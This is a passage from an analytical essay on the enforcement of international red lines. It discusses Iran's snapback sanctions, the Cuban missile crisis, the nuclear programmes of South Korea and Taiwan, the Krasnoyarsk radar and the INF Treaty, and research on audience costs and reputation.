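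The three governments stopped delaying because the expiry date was approaching. On 28 August 2025, after the bombing and with 51 days left, they notified the Council. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium enriched to 60 percent and resumed talks with the United States. Iran's agreement with the IAEA in Cairo did not satisfy them. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got only four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September.

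Nobody had to use a veto. If the question had instead been whether to impose sanctions, the same governments with the same opinions would have produced the opposite result, because nine votes would have been just enough to pass the sanctions and Russia or China would then have vetoed them.

Russia and China said that the notification was void. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped steps in its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in January 2020 and spent years trying to resolve the matter. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue was over. Russia and China have refused to apply the restored sanctions and opposed reviving the UN bodies that used to monitor them.

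Other governments did apply the UN sanctions. The European Union restored its own measures on 29 September, including a ban on Iranian oil and a freeze on the central bank's assets, and Turkey froze the assets of Iranian companies and individuals. Iran's currency fell to a record low of more than 1.1 million rials to the dollar that weekend. But the UN resolutions concentrate on arms, missiles, nuclear goods and named companies, and never banned Iranian oil exports. American sanctions had already driven most oil buyers away. China took about 90% of Iran's exported oil and kept buying it in the following months.

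The sanctions may have contributed to the economic crisis that led Iranians to protest at the end of December 2025. Once the war began two months later, their effect could no longer be measured separately. They did not get Iran to give up enrichment, which the old resolutions demand, and they left the Europeans with no similar threat to make.

### What an automatic penalty leaves to judgement

A penalty that follows automatically from a finding gives officials a reason to avoid the finding. In the 1980s, American officials also had a reason to keep Pakistan's conduct out of the news. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes a secret visit to Zia in July 1982 by Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA. Walters told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's efforts to buy weapons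 technology, when publicity about them could have endangered American aid. In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that the State Department had alerted Pakistan's government to an urgent problem before Pervez was arrested. Some journalists have alleged that officials warned Pakistan of the coming arrest, and one of Pervez's main associates did leave the country in time. It is unclear from the documents released so far what the warning contained.

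American law on military coups is a plainer example. It bars most aid to a government whose army has overthrown an elected leader, and it still restricted aid to Pakistan in October 2001, after the nuclear sanctions had been lifted. In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi. The Obama administration wanted to keep its influence in Egypt, and the State Department announced that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place. Since nobody made that finding, the ban on aid did not take effect.

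Officials can also withhold a certificate when there has been no violation. In 2015 Congress required the president to certify every ninety days that Iran was carrying out the nuclear deal and that the sanctions relief was still justified. Trump certified twice in 2017 and then refused in October, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. His refusal gave Congress sixty days to restore sanctions by a fast-track procedure, but Congress did not do so. In both countries' cases, the president's policy explains the decision on whether to certify better than the inspectors' or intelligence reports do.

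A condition that everybody can see reduces this problem. No American official could have denied India's tests in 1998 the way Reagan's officials denied that Pakistan had a bomb. But the conditions that are easiest to see tend to be met late, as the debate over the four candidate red lines for Iran showed. By the time India tested in May 1998, it already had the weapons. Snapback instead let one government decide that a breach was serious, which made the finding easy but gave Russia and China more room to reject the outcome.

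Governments also have to agree to an automatic trigger, which may be why there are so few. Snapback had unusual advantages. Russia and China had voted for the sanctions between 2006 and 2010, and in 2015 they were agreeing to lift them on a condition. Iran accepted the arrangement because it came with relief worth tens of billions of dollars. The Council had no comparable relief to withdraw from North Korea in 2017. It could have written the lower petroleum limits into Resolution 2397 and made them take effect at the next launch, without another vote. That would have been simple to draft, but China supplied nearly all of North Korea's oil and was unlikely to give up control over when to cut it.

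## Cases in which the line was enforced

Some governments have made the other side reverse course after it crossed a red line, even without an automatic penalty. In October 1962, twelve days after President Kennedy learned of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Soviet Union agreed to remove them. American threats stopped secret nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1989 Soviet leaders agreed to tear down a radar that violated an arms control treaty. In 2019 the United States carried out a threat over a Russian missile, but Russia kept the missile.

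### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending arms to Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, and Republican senators accused Kennedy of ignoring the danger. On 4 September he issued a statement, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*. It said that American intelligence had found anti-aircraft missiles, torpedo boats and about 3,500 Soviet technicians, but had no evidence of an organised Soviet combat force or of offensive ground-to-ground missiles. "Were it to be otherwise," Kennedy said, "the gravest issues would arise." He gave a similar warning on 13 September.

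The warnings came too late to deter anyone, because Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had decided to send the missiles that spring. The first of them reached Cuba in September. On 11 September his government announced that the arms it was sending were purely defensive, a claim that Kennedy (1962) quoted in his television address of 22 October. Kennedy had probably thought the line was safe to draw, since it quieted his critics by forbidding something he did not expect the Soviet Union to do. According to *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting* (Gromyko, 1962), Kennedy told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, at the White House on 18 October that his own actions were meant to calm public opinion and that he had no intention of invading Cuba. Kennedy also read him the September statement, but did not mention the missiles, which he had known about for two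 days.

A U-2 spy plane had photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th. That morning his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said that with a quick air strike the United States would be "simply doing what we said we would do", according to the JFK Library's transcript. That evening, according to the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*, Kennedy said he should have announced in September that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. But he had said the opposite, and he thought that doing nothing now would increase the risks. Some of his advisers doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much, and Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, calls it a scandal that the two countries came so close to nuclear war over fairly minor strategic and political gains. The gains no longer looked minor to Kennedy, partly because he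 had publicly warned against the missiles.

Intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days, and Kennedy decided to use that time to consider his options, according to *Coercive Diplomacy*. Most of his advisers at first wanted an air strike, but nobody could promise that it would destroy every missile, and it would certainly kill Soviet soldiers. The heads of the armed forces said they would rather do nothing than bomb only the medium-range missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Kim and Martín argue in *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) that the advisers' choices depended on whether they thought the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

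Kennedy chose a naval blockade to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. The quarantine did not remove the missiles already there, but it let Khrushchev take the first step back by turning his ships around, and those carrying weapons did turn back. It also gave both governments time to bargain.

Work on the missile sites continued, so the quarantine alone was not going to get the missiles out. The United States gathered troops and aircraft in the south-east for an attack on Cuba. Khrushchev had no comparable forces nearby, so he could not credibly make the kind of threat he had made over Berlin, where geography favoured him. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional threats between nuclear powers, describes his warning to the American envoy John McCloy that he would answer one new American division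 in Germany with two of his own.

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded, in a second letter, that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, and a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised to remove the Jupiters if the promise stayed secret, according to Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022). Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. He later agreed to remove his bombers as well, and the Jupiters left Turkey the following spring.

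Those involved denied the trade for years, so many people drew the wrong lesson about what had worked. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how Kennedy conferred with two reporters on an article that embarrassed Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, who had suggested giving up bases. The magazine argues that the false account encouraged later American governments to rely on force when they might have negotiated. Morgan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023) traces how historians' view of the crisis changed from an American victory to a "dangerous draw" that owed something to compromise and luck.

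Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba was less firm than his secret promise about Turkey. He had made it conditional on international inspection in Cuba, which Castro refused, and according to the chronology in Slantchev (2019), the United States withdrew the pledge on 14 December. The United States still did not invade, and the Soviet missiles did not return.

### A frightened violator

Altman's doctoral thesis uses the crisis as one example of governments looking for weak points in a red line. In a later article he examined eleven red lines from the crisis, using White House recordings and minutes, American intelligence papers, Soviet cables and notes from Soviet leadership meetings. Even after he filtered the noise from the tape of the session at which Kennedy's team drafted the September statement, he could be sure only of Kennedy's voice.

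He was testing the common belief that a government loses credibility if it fails to punish a crossing. He found that the threat of retaliation can be most frightening just after a crossing, a period he calls a "window of credibility". The declarer has a new reason to strike, and the crossing party doesn't know whether the declarer will. If the declarer moves quickly, it can offer not to retaliate in exchange for a concession. The offer is worth much less later, because the crossing party no longer expects an attack.

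On 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers planned to bomb the responsible anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down an American plane. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy held back. A few hours later, Robert Kennedy raised the shooting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and warned that American planes would return fire next time, which could start a chain of retaliation. He asked for an answer by the next day and got one.

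It is hard to know how much the shooting down of the plane contributed. Khrushchev's son Sergei stressed it in his account of his father's decision, but Khrushchev's memoirs give it less weight. The Jupiter offer, the threat of invasion and an alarming letter from Castro all reached Moscow within about a day of the shooting. Altman himself accepts that the risk of war and the Jupiter concession helped bring about the withdrawal.

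Other lines in the crisis had different outcomes:

- **Soviet troops in Cuba.** Kennedy's September statement also covered organised combat forces. The Soviet Union eventually had about 41,000 troops on the island, far more than American intelligence realised. Most left later, but more because relations with Castro had soured than because of American threats.
- **An American attack on Cuba.** On 11 September the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would mean war. The United States prepared to invade but never did.
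- **Soviet ships at the quarantine line.** Khrushchev wrote on 24 October that he would not order his captains to obey the quarantine. By then his government had already told most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back.

The article also supports the advice to be exact about the demand and vague about the response. Kennedy's September statement named ground-to-ground missiles, so Khrushchev gained little by calling them defensive. Its warning that "the gravest issues" would arise did not commit Kennedy to any particular action, so he could choose the quarantine later.

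All this evidence comes from one crisis between two governments that both feared nuclear war, and Altman suggests that this fear may have made them enforce their lines less aggressively. Still, the idea fits the Syrian deal of 2013 well. Within twenty-four days of the Ghouta attack, Obama had agreed to drop a threatened strike in exchange for Assad giving up his declared chemical weapons, while the threat was already losing support in Congress.

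### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee, who worried that the rest would follow, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. By 1975 he was buying a reprocessing plant from France, which could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. India had used plutonium in its first nuclear test the year before, and American officials decided to stop the sale.

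American officials never threatened South Korea in public, but the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, told Park Chung-hee's government that it was risking its nuclear cooperation and wider security partnership with the United States. Members of Congress held up an American loan for a South Korean power reactor. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also pressed Park. In January 1976 he cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

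The threat worked because Park wanted a bomb in case the American troops left, and pursuing one might make them leave. The troops already stood between Seoul and the North Korean army, while a nuclear weapon was years away, so he might lose them before he had anything to replace them. If he stopped, he could expect them to stay. As in Schelling's account of threats, this one depended on the promise that came with it. When President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, South Korean interest in nuclear weapons revived. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Most accounts date the end of the programme to the early 1980s, when Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, wanted Ronald Reagan's support.

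Taiwan was a harder case. Its government had begun weapons work after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and it ran a Canadian research reactor similar to the one India had used. In 1976 IAEA inspectors found problems with its nuclear accounts, and American newspapers reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel. Washington objected, and that September Taiwan promised to give up reprocessing. The next year, under American pressure, it shut the reactor for a time and dismantled some equipment.

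But the work resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of it. Without an informant, the United States might have learned too late. American officials demanded that Taiwan close the reactor for good, and it did so within about two months. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for fuel for its nuclear power stations, which supplied a large share of its electricity. It had lost its defence treaty with Washington in 1980, after the United States recognised the government in Beijing. Like Carter's plan for Korea, that weakened the American promise of protection, and it may help explain why Taiwan tried again.

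### Threats that nobody counts

Nicholas Miller, who worked with Altman on the four weaknesses, argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that American sanctions can stop a nuclear programme if the government pursuing it expects them and depends on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. The government must expect sanctions either because Congress has written them into law or because the United States has already begun to impose them. Miller tested this argument with statistics and with case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran.

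Judging sanctions only by the cases in which governments imposed them misses most of the successes. Suppose that ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea when they learn that it would bring sanctions. The other two don't depend on it and go ahead, and the United States sanctions them without effect. The record then shows two attempts and two failures, although the threat stopped eight governments. This is a selection effect. Governments that fear sanctions stop before anyone has to impose them, so those that end up under sanctions are mostly the ones that have decided they can bear them.

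South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because they began their nuclear weapons programmes before Congress passed its main non-proliferation laws in 1976 and 1977, and before they had good reason to think that Washington would act. Historians can therefore see that the work stopped after the United States threatened them. After the 1970s, a government as dependent on the United States as South Korea would have known the consequences before it started. Many of the governments that went ahead, such as Iran's after its 1979 revolution, needed little from the United States.

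Four political scientists and historians reviewed the book in a roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) and broadly accepted this. One of them, Matthew Fuhrmann, inferred that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today if the United States had not adopted its policies. That claim is very hard to check, because a government that never started a programme leaves little evidence of why. Some of Miller's silent successes must be governments that would not have built a bomb anyway.

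The reviewers also named other causes. Julia Macdonald and Jayita Sarkar pointed to the countries that sell nuclear technology, which agreed on tighter export rules in the mid-1970s, just as American threats became more credible. South Korea could not have bought its plant if France had refused to sell, so the two effects are hard to separate. Andrew Coe thought that Miller underrated inducements. If taking away something valuable can stop a programme, offering something equally valuable should be able to as well, as long as the other side believes the offer. The Korean case suggests that it can, since keeping American troops there was an inducement and withdrawing them was a threat.

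Coe's other objection is that American threats were more effective in the 1970s partly because the Soviet Union was quietly making similar ones. He and Jane Vaynman argue that the two superpowers colluded against the spread of nuclear weapons because each knew that if it let its allies have them, the other would do the same. South Korea and Taiwan therefore had no rival superpower to turn to for support, whereas North Korea later had China and, more recently, Russia.

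### A radar and a missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It let each country build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a defence of the whole country. In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

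The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration did not believe this and called the radar a violation in its reports to Congress. Soviet officials complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 they let a group of American congressmen tour the half-built site, and the next month they stopped construction. The United States declared in 1988 that it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood.

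In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar openly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Demolition began in 1990. The admission was easier for Shevardnadze because earlier leaders had chosen the site, and his government was already blaming them for much else. By Soviet accounts, they chose it because building in the far north would have been slower and more expensive.

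The second violation ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile in the banned range. Russia replied that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States named it in late 2017 as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was just under 500 kilometres.

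In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia had tested the 9M729 that way at long range, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a shorter one. Each set of tests looked legal on its own. Concluding that Russia had broken the treaty depended on knowing that both sets used the same missile, and the United States would not publish all its intelligence on that point.

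By the time the United States moved to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Russia had deployed the 9M729, a missile that the United States said violated it. The United States had protested for years, imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and begun research on a missile of its own. In December 2018, with the support of its NATO allies, it gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance, and in February 2019 it gave formal notice that it would leave. Russia showed foreign officers a launch canister but did not show them a flight or destroy any of the missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden.

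The United States enforced the line in the sense that it set a deadline and then left the treaty, as it had said it would. But its withdrawal also freed Russia from the treaty. Iklé's cheater at worst ended up even, and Russia did better than that, because it already had the missile while the Americans were still developing theirs. President Putin had also complained in 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while several of its neighbours freely built such missiles. In the autumn of 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country.

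American supporters of withdrawal reasonably argued that it made little sense to stay in a treaty Russia was breaking when China was not a party and had built a large force of these missiles. The United States also wanted some for the Pacific. This explains the decision well, but it also means that the United States was giving up a treaty it no longer wanted much. In the 1980s, by contrast, the Soviet Union badly wanted a new strategic treaty and wanted to keep the old one, partly to restrain Reagan's missile defence plans. It had to choose between those aims and an unfinished radar that satellites could easily see and that was useless until it worked.

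### Conditions that recur

Four conditions come up repeatedly when a government manages to get a crossing reversed. The crossing party depends on the declarer, the declarer can bear the response it has threatened, the crossing party has a way out, and the declarer acts quickly. The five cases differ on most of them:

| Case | What the crossing party wanted from the declarer | Way out | Time to an outcome | Outcome |
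|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | No attack on Cuba | Pledge not to invade; secret removal of the Jupiters | 12 days from discovery | Missiles removed |
| South Korean reprocessing plant | Troops, loans, reactors | Alliance and power reactors kept | About a year | Purchase cancelled |
| Taiwanese weapons work | Arms and reactor fuel | Power reactors kept | Months, in 1976–77 and again in 1988 | Stopped, resumed, stopped |
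| Krasnoyarsk radar | A treaty on strategic weapons | Blame on earlier leaders | 6 years from discovery | Radar demolished |
| 9M729 missile | Very little | Destroy the missile, keep the treaty | 5 years from public accusation | Treaty ended |

The United States drew the line in every case, and it had more money and allies than almost any other government. The cases are also few, and most were included because the threat succeeded.

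**Dependence on the declarer.** South Korea and Taiwan support the condition that the target should depend on the declarer, but Pakistan does not. Zia relied on American aid in the 1980s and still broke Reagan's 5 percent enrichment limit, because he could see that Washington needed him too. Israel was in a similar position in 1969. Dependence seems to help only when it is mostly one-sided. Cuba shows that a declarer can sometimes enforce a line without it, since the Soviet Union did not need American trade or protection.

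**Declarers chose responses they could bear.** Kennedy chose a quarantine he could live with over an air strike, and Clinton's advisers set aside a raid in 1994 because they feared a war in Korea. The United States could easily bear leaving the INF Treaty, but its withdrawal was just as easy for Russia to bear. A response has to hurt the party that crossed the line much more than the declarer, which is often difficult because a government that hurts a rival badly can usually expect to be hurt back.

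In each of these cases, the party that crossed the line had a way out. Khrushchev got American missiles removed from Turkey, and Park kept American troops in South Korea. In 2018 and 2019, Russia could have preserved the INF Treaty by destroying a modest number of missiles, but it chose to keep them. Taiwan agreed to stop in 1976 and then secretly resumed its nuclear work, so an offer can achieve less than it seems to unless someone keeps checking compliance. The crossing party has to value what it gets for stopping more than what it gives up, and the party that declared the line may misjudge this.

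**Speed.** Altman's window of credibility suggests that a declarer should act within days. But the outcome at Krasnoyarsk took six years, and Iran gave up 20 percent enrichment in 2013 after almost four. Fear of an imminent attack had little to do with the Krasnoyarsk outcome. Acting fast doesn't guarantee success either, since India kept its weapons despite Clinton's prompt sanctions in 1998 and Syria went on using chlorine after the missile strike of 2017. Speed matters most when the crossing party could soon finish something that is hard to undo. The missiles in Cuba would soon be ready to fire, and North Korea needed only weeks to pull the fuel rods that held the evidence of its past nuclear work. The United States had more time to deal with the half-built radar at Krasnoyarsk, particularly after the Soviet Union stopped building it.

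## Whether an unenforced line weakens later threats

A government that does not respond when its red line is crossed may find its threats taken less seriously in other disputes. Anne Holper, a conflict researcher at the European University Viadrina, argued in DW's *Political 'red lines'* (2024) that a declarer that does not follow through loses credibility and power, and that this loss may be much more serious than the harm from the crossing itself. Schelling held a strong version of this idea. He thought that American commitments around the world depended on one another, and that the United States had been right to fight in Korea largely to save face. On this view, Obama's retreat in 2013 also gave governments far from Syria reason to doubt American threats.

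One unenforced line damages the declarer's credibility everywhere only if other governments see the inaction as a broken threat, attribute it to the declarer's character rather than the circumstances, and expect the same behaviour in another dispute, where the stakes and perhaps the leader are different. That expectation must also be strong enough to change what they do.

Declarers can often deny that they failed to carry out a threat. In March 2024 President Biden called an Israeli ground offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, a red line. Israeli troops went in that May, but the White House said that Israel had not crossed the line because this was not a "major ground operation". *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) describes other excuses. A declarer can claim that a minor step, such as boycotting the Olympics, carried out the threat, or promise to respond later by spending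 more on defence. Other governments may not believe these excuses, but the excuses make it less clear what they should learn from the episode.

### What leaders pay at home

Leaders may also lose standing with their own voters when they make an empty threat. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called this loss an audience cost and argued that it makes threats believable. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and either can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses by backing down.

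Suppose a leader rates conceding at 0 and war at minus 5, so he would rather concede than fight. If his audience cost grows by 1 a week, conceding is worth minus 6 after six weeks, and he now prefers war. An opponent who understands this and wants to avoid war should give way. If both leaders reach that point before either gives way, they fight. Because a leader who bluffs risks ending up in a war, escalating in public gives some evidence of how far he will go.

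Leaders will seldom leave a red line unenforced if audience costs are large, but if those costs are small, a public threat adds little to what the other side already believes. Counting the leaders whom voters have punished can't settle how large the costs are, because leaders who expect punishment avoid bluffing. The same selection effect hides the successes of American sanctions threats.

The political scientist Michael Tomz avoided the problem by running experiments. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), he gave Americans a story about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president stays out from the start. In another, he threatens to push the invader back and then does nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version. Respondents complained that he had been inconsistent, had damaged the country's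 credibility or was incompetent. The extra disapproval appeared under many conditions and grew with the level of escalation.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, read Tomz's results more narrowly. The penalty grew if the president backed down after fighting had begun, but Tomz had no evidence that a show of force beforehand increased it. In Fearon's theory, leaders tie their own hands at that earlier stage. Tomz also had not compared the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war, and a president who would lose 16 points by retreating might lose more in a bad war. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that Tomz's comparison does not separate people who dislike the broken promise from people who dislike the threat itself.

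Snyder and Borghard doubted that the penalty matters much outside surveys, which draw attention to the broken promise in a way that news coverage may not. They reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states and chose those where audience costs should be easiest to find, with a clear ultimatum or a public argument about national honour. They studied Suez, the Iran hostage crisis, the 1962 war between China and India and the Cuban missile crisis in detail. They found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

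They explain this partly by noting that leaders rarely make threats that bind them. Kennedy's "gravest issues" and Obama's "enormous consequences" are typical of the vaguer language leaders use. The other part of the explanation is that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Obama's retreat in 2013 fits this second explanation well. Polls that September showed a clear majority of Americans against air strikes, so many of the people who might have punished him for inconsistency preferred the result.

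The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012). He studied twelve great-power crises between 1875 and 1962 that involved at least one democratic power and ended without war. He found that democratic leaders avoided tying their own hands, that opponents paid little attention when leaders did tie them, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. In 1962, for example, Khrushchev's officials had plenty of information about Kennedy's domestic troubles but ignored it.

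Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objected that two of Trachtenberg's claims don't fit together. If leaders avoid public commitments because these would bind them, their opponents should notice when they make one. Slantchev also used Trachtenberg's own cases against him. In 1911 Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, the German foreign secretary, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling during a quarrel with France over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for less. Both claims can be true, though, if audience costs are real at home but hard to see from abroad. Snyder and Borghard give a reason to expect this. People tend to see an opposing country as more united than it is, and to explain its actions by its character.

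The historians might also have found no evidence even if the theory were right, because a leader who wanted to trap himself in front of the voters would have had good reason not to write that down. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, therefore think the archives cannot refute the theory, although they share some of the doubts about it.

In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to imagine that a foreign country wanted the United States to remove a base from a neighbouring country. When the foreign leader threatened force and then did nothing, respondents expected his approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat. They expected almost the same drop for a dictator as for an elected leader. The threat also made them think an attack more likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy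 and 23.7 for a dictatorship. So ordinary people can follow Fearon's reasoning when a short scenario sets it out, but Khrushchev had no such scenario. The experiment also did not test whether respondents would believe the same leader's next threat.

### What other governments conclude

Foreign governments may decide that a state is bluffing if it leaves a red line unenforced, whatever its own voters think. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that this happens less often than leaders fear. He based this on people's psychological tendency to explain behaviour they dislike by the other person's character and behaviour they like by the situation. When a rival backs down, its opponents are pleased, so they conclude that it had no choice this time and do not count on it backing down again. Mercer tested the argument on three crises before the First World War,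 over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911, and found that governments seldom gave a rival a reputation for weakness.

Allies, by contrast, dislike a retreat, so on Mercer's account they may well attribute it to the retreating state's character. The 2013 retreat should then have done more damage in France than in Russia, and France is where Lewis and Tertrais found damage.

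Daryl Press reached the same conclusion about rivals by a different method in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He tested whether leaders judge a threat by the other side's record of keeping its word or by whether it now has the power to act and enough at stake to do so. His evidence was what officials said in private during the crises of 1938 and 1939, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. Berlin is his best case. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave the city. He let the deadline pass, issued another in 1961 and dropped that too. American and British officials still took him more seriously as the Soviet nuclear force grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if broken threats ruined credibility.

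The usual counterexample is Hitler, who told his generals in August 1939 that his enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before. Press replied that Hitler's case for attacking Poland rested mostly on the military balance and on how little Britain and France could do to help Poland. That is a fair reading of most of the argument, but Hitler did cite Munich, and it is hard to know how much the rest of his case depended on it.

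In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down were more likely to face a new challenge afterwards. They used a standard record of disputes in which states threatened, displayed or used force, and they allowed for military power and other differences between states.

### How both can be right

Crises are a poor place to look for the effects of reputation, because some of those effects come before a crisis begins. Suppose a state backs down, and two of its ten rivals decide that it is weak and challenge it, while the other eight leave it alone. A historian who reads the two challengers' papers will find discussions of troops, terrain and the value of the territory, because by then nobody needs to argue that the state is weak. Reputation helped determine which rivals started a crisis, but a study confined to crises cannot show this.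 Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make much the same argument. They add that governments may use past behaviour to judge an opponent's interests, which Press treats as a competing explanation.

Their own method has the reverse weakness, because the data record who challenged whom but not what anybody believed. A state may back down because it cares little about the issue or has too many commitments, and its rivals may challenge it again for the same reason, without considering its reputation. Analysts can measure and allow for armies and economies, but nobody has a good measure of how much a government cares about an issue.

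The two sides also answer different questions. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result is an average over many disputes, a large share of them between neighbours who quarrel repeatedly, so it does not show whether a retreat in one region invites an attack in another. Mercer and Press studied a handful of great-power crises in which the stakes were enormous and the leaders had abundant intelligence about each other. Reputation probably matters more when a government has less other information about its opponent.

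A reputation for carrying out threats may belong more to the leader than to the country. In survey experiments published in 2018, Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth found that people attach reputations to both leaders and states, and give the leader's more weight when the leader has more influence over policy. If so, a new president partly starts afresh. Trump's missile strike on Syria in April 2017, less than three months after he took office, would have been hard to predict from Obama's conduct in 2013.

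### From Damascus to Crimea

In late February 2014, five months after the deal on Syria's chemical weapons, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March. Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy. Laurent Fabius, France's foreign minister during the Syrian crisis, has also linked Crimea to Syria. There is some support for this link, since Obama was still president and Putin had seen at first hand, while negotiating with him over Syria, how little he wanted another war. Putin could reasonably have concluded that Obama would not fight for a country the United States had no obligation to defend.

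He could have concluded that without Syria, though. Ukraine was not a member of NATO, and Obama had drawn no red line around Crimea. Russia already had a large naval base at Sevastopol and troops on the peninsula. As Obama pointed out to Goldberg in 2016, Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq. If a recent record of using force did not protect Georgia, a strike on Syria would probably not have protected Ukraine.

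The timing suggests that events in Kyiv prompted Russia's seizure of Crimea. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled the capital on the night of 21 February after months of protests. In a Russian television film the next year, Putin said he had ordered work to begin on taking back Crimea at the end of an all-night meeting on 23 February. The medal that Russia's defence ministry issued for the operation dates its start to 20 February, which suggests some earlier planning, but that date also fell at the height of the violence in Kyiv. Putin said in the same film that he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. This may have been boasting, but it suggests he was not sure that the West would do nothing.

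It is also unclear what Russia should have learned from Syria. In *Fighting for Credibility* (2016), Frank Harvey and John Mitton argue that Obama's threat worked in September 2013 because the United States had carried out earlier threats, including those against Serbia and Iraq. If one retreat affects a country's credibility, its longer record of carrying out threats should too.

The Syrian deal may have helped Russia by giving the United States a practical reason, one that had little to do with reputation, to limit their quarrel over Crimea. In March 2014 the chemicals were still leaving Syria, and Russia was helping to make sure Assad handed them over. The United States also needed Russian cooperation in the talks with Iran. The Kremlin's papers on the decision to seize Crimea are closed, so nobody can rule out some influence from the unenforced red line of 2013, but the known evidence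 suggests that the red line played a small part at most.

### Russia's warnings over arms for Ukraine

Since its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has been the one declaring red lines. Its warnings are a better test than Crimea because the same leader issued most of them to the same governments in the same war. If unenforced threats ever weaken later ones, they should do so here.

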